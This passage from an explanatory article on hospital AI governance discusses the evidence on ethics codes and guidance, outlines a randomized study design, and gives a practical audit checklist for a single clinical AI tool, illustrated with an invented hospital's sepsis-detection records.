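A code of ethics also differs from a requirement that makes someone responsible, sets a threshold and attaches a consequence to missing it. The experiment gives reason to doubt that publishing principles is enough, but it doesn't show whether enforced requirements work. Hospital testing increased between 2023 and 2024 as guidance multiplied, but rules, software features and public worry about bias were growing too, so the guidance may not have caused the increase. None of the studies here compares patients' outcomes in hospitals that follow a value framework with outcomes in those that don't, and the Joint Commission's certification is only about six months old.

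A funder could find out whether helping independent hospitals with local testing leads more of them to do it, by offering the help to a randomly chosen half first. With about 95 hospitals in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 41% to 61% in the share that test all or most of their models for accuracy. They would also need to record what hospitals changed after testing, since testing helps patients only if hospitals act on the results. Detecting an effect on deaths or injuries would take a much larger study.

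### A short audit

A board member, journalist, patient representative or prospective buyer can learn a good deal from one tool. The auditor should ask for a list of every AI system in use and choose one, because a hospital that chooses will probably offer its best. A hospital that cannot produce the list has already given an important answer. For the chosen tool, the auditor then asks for existing records, with dates:

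| Good | What to ask for | A hollow answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before use | The local test report, with the number of cases and the pass mark set beforehand | "The regulator has approved it" |
| Correcting dataset bias | Sensitivity and the number of cases for each group, and what changed as a result | "The model does not use race" |
| Informed consent | The words that patients see, and for tools they can refuse, how many refused last month | "It is covered in the admission form" |
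| Human supervision | How often staff rejected an output, how long they had to check it, and who can stop the tool | "There is always a human in the loop" |
| Monitoring | The latest results, and what staff did the last time one crossed its trigger | "A committee reviews it regularly" |
| Redress | One case followed from the error to what the patient learned and received | "We have had no complaints" |

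A general statement may be true without showing that the tool serves patients well, so the auditor should always ask for the most recent example of what it describes.

The auditor should also recalculate at least one figure. At the invented hospital, three months of records include about 125 sepsis cases, enough to measure the tool's overall sensitivity to within about seven percentage points. Group B has far fewer cases, so the auditor should ask for a full year of records for that group. If the hospital reports only the overall sensitivity, the recalculation will reveal the lower sensitivity for group B.

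Next, the auditor can pick five of the roughly 20 group B patients whose sepsis the tool missed in the past year. For each, the hospital should be able to produce the tool's score, the time a nurse or doctor recognised the sepsis, and a note of whether anyone told the patient or family that the tool had missed it. Someone with authority to see medical records has to do this part, unless the hospital first removes names and other identifying details.

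A hospital should ask the developer similar questions before signing the contract. It can ask where and when the developer collected the training data, how many patients came from each group, and in which patients or settings the tool has not been tested. The developer may be justified in withholding source code as proprietary, but that is a poor reason for not disclosing how many older patients were in the test. If the developer says it has not tested the tool on children, the hospital can restrict its use to adults.

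The same applies to a hospital that admits it has never measured the tool's performance in group B. The auditor can ask who will measure it and by what date, then return on that date and ask for the result.
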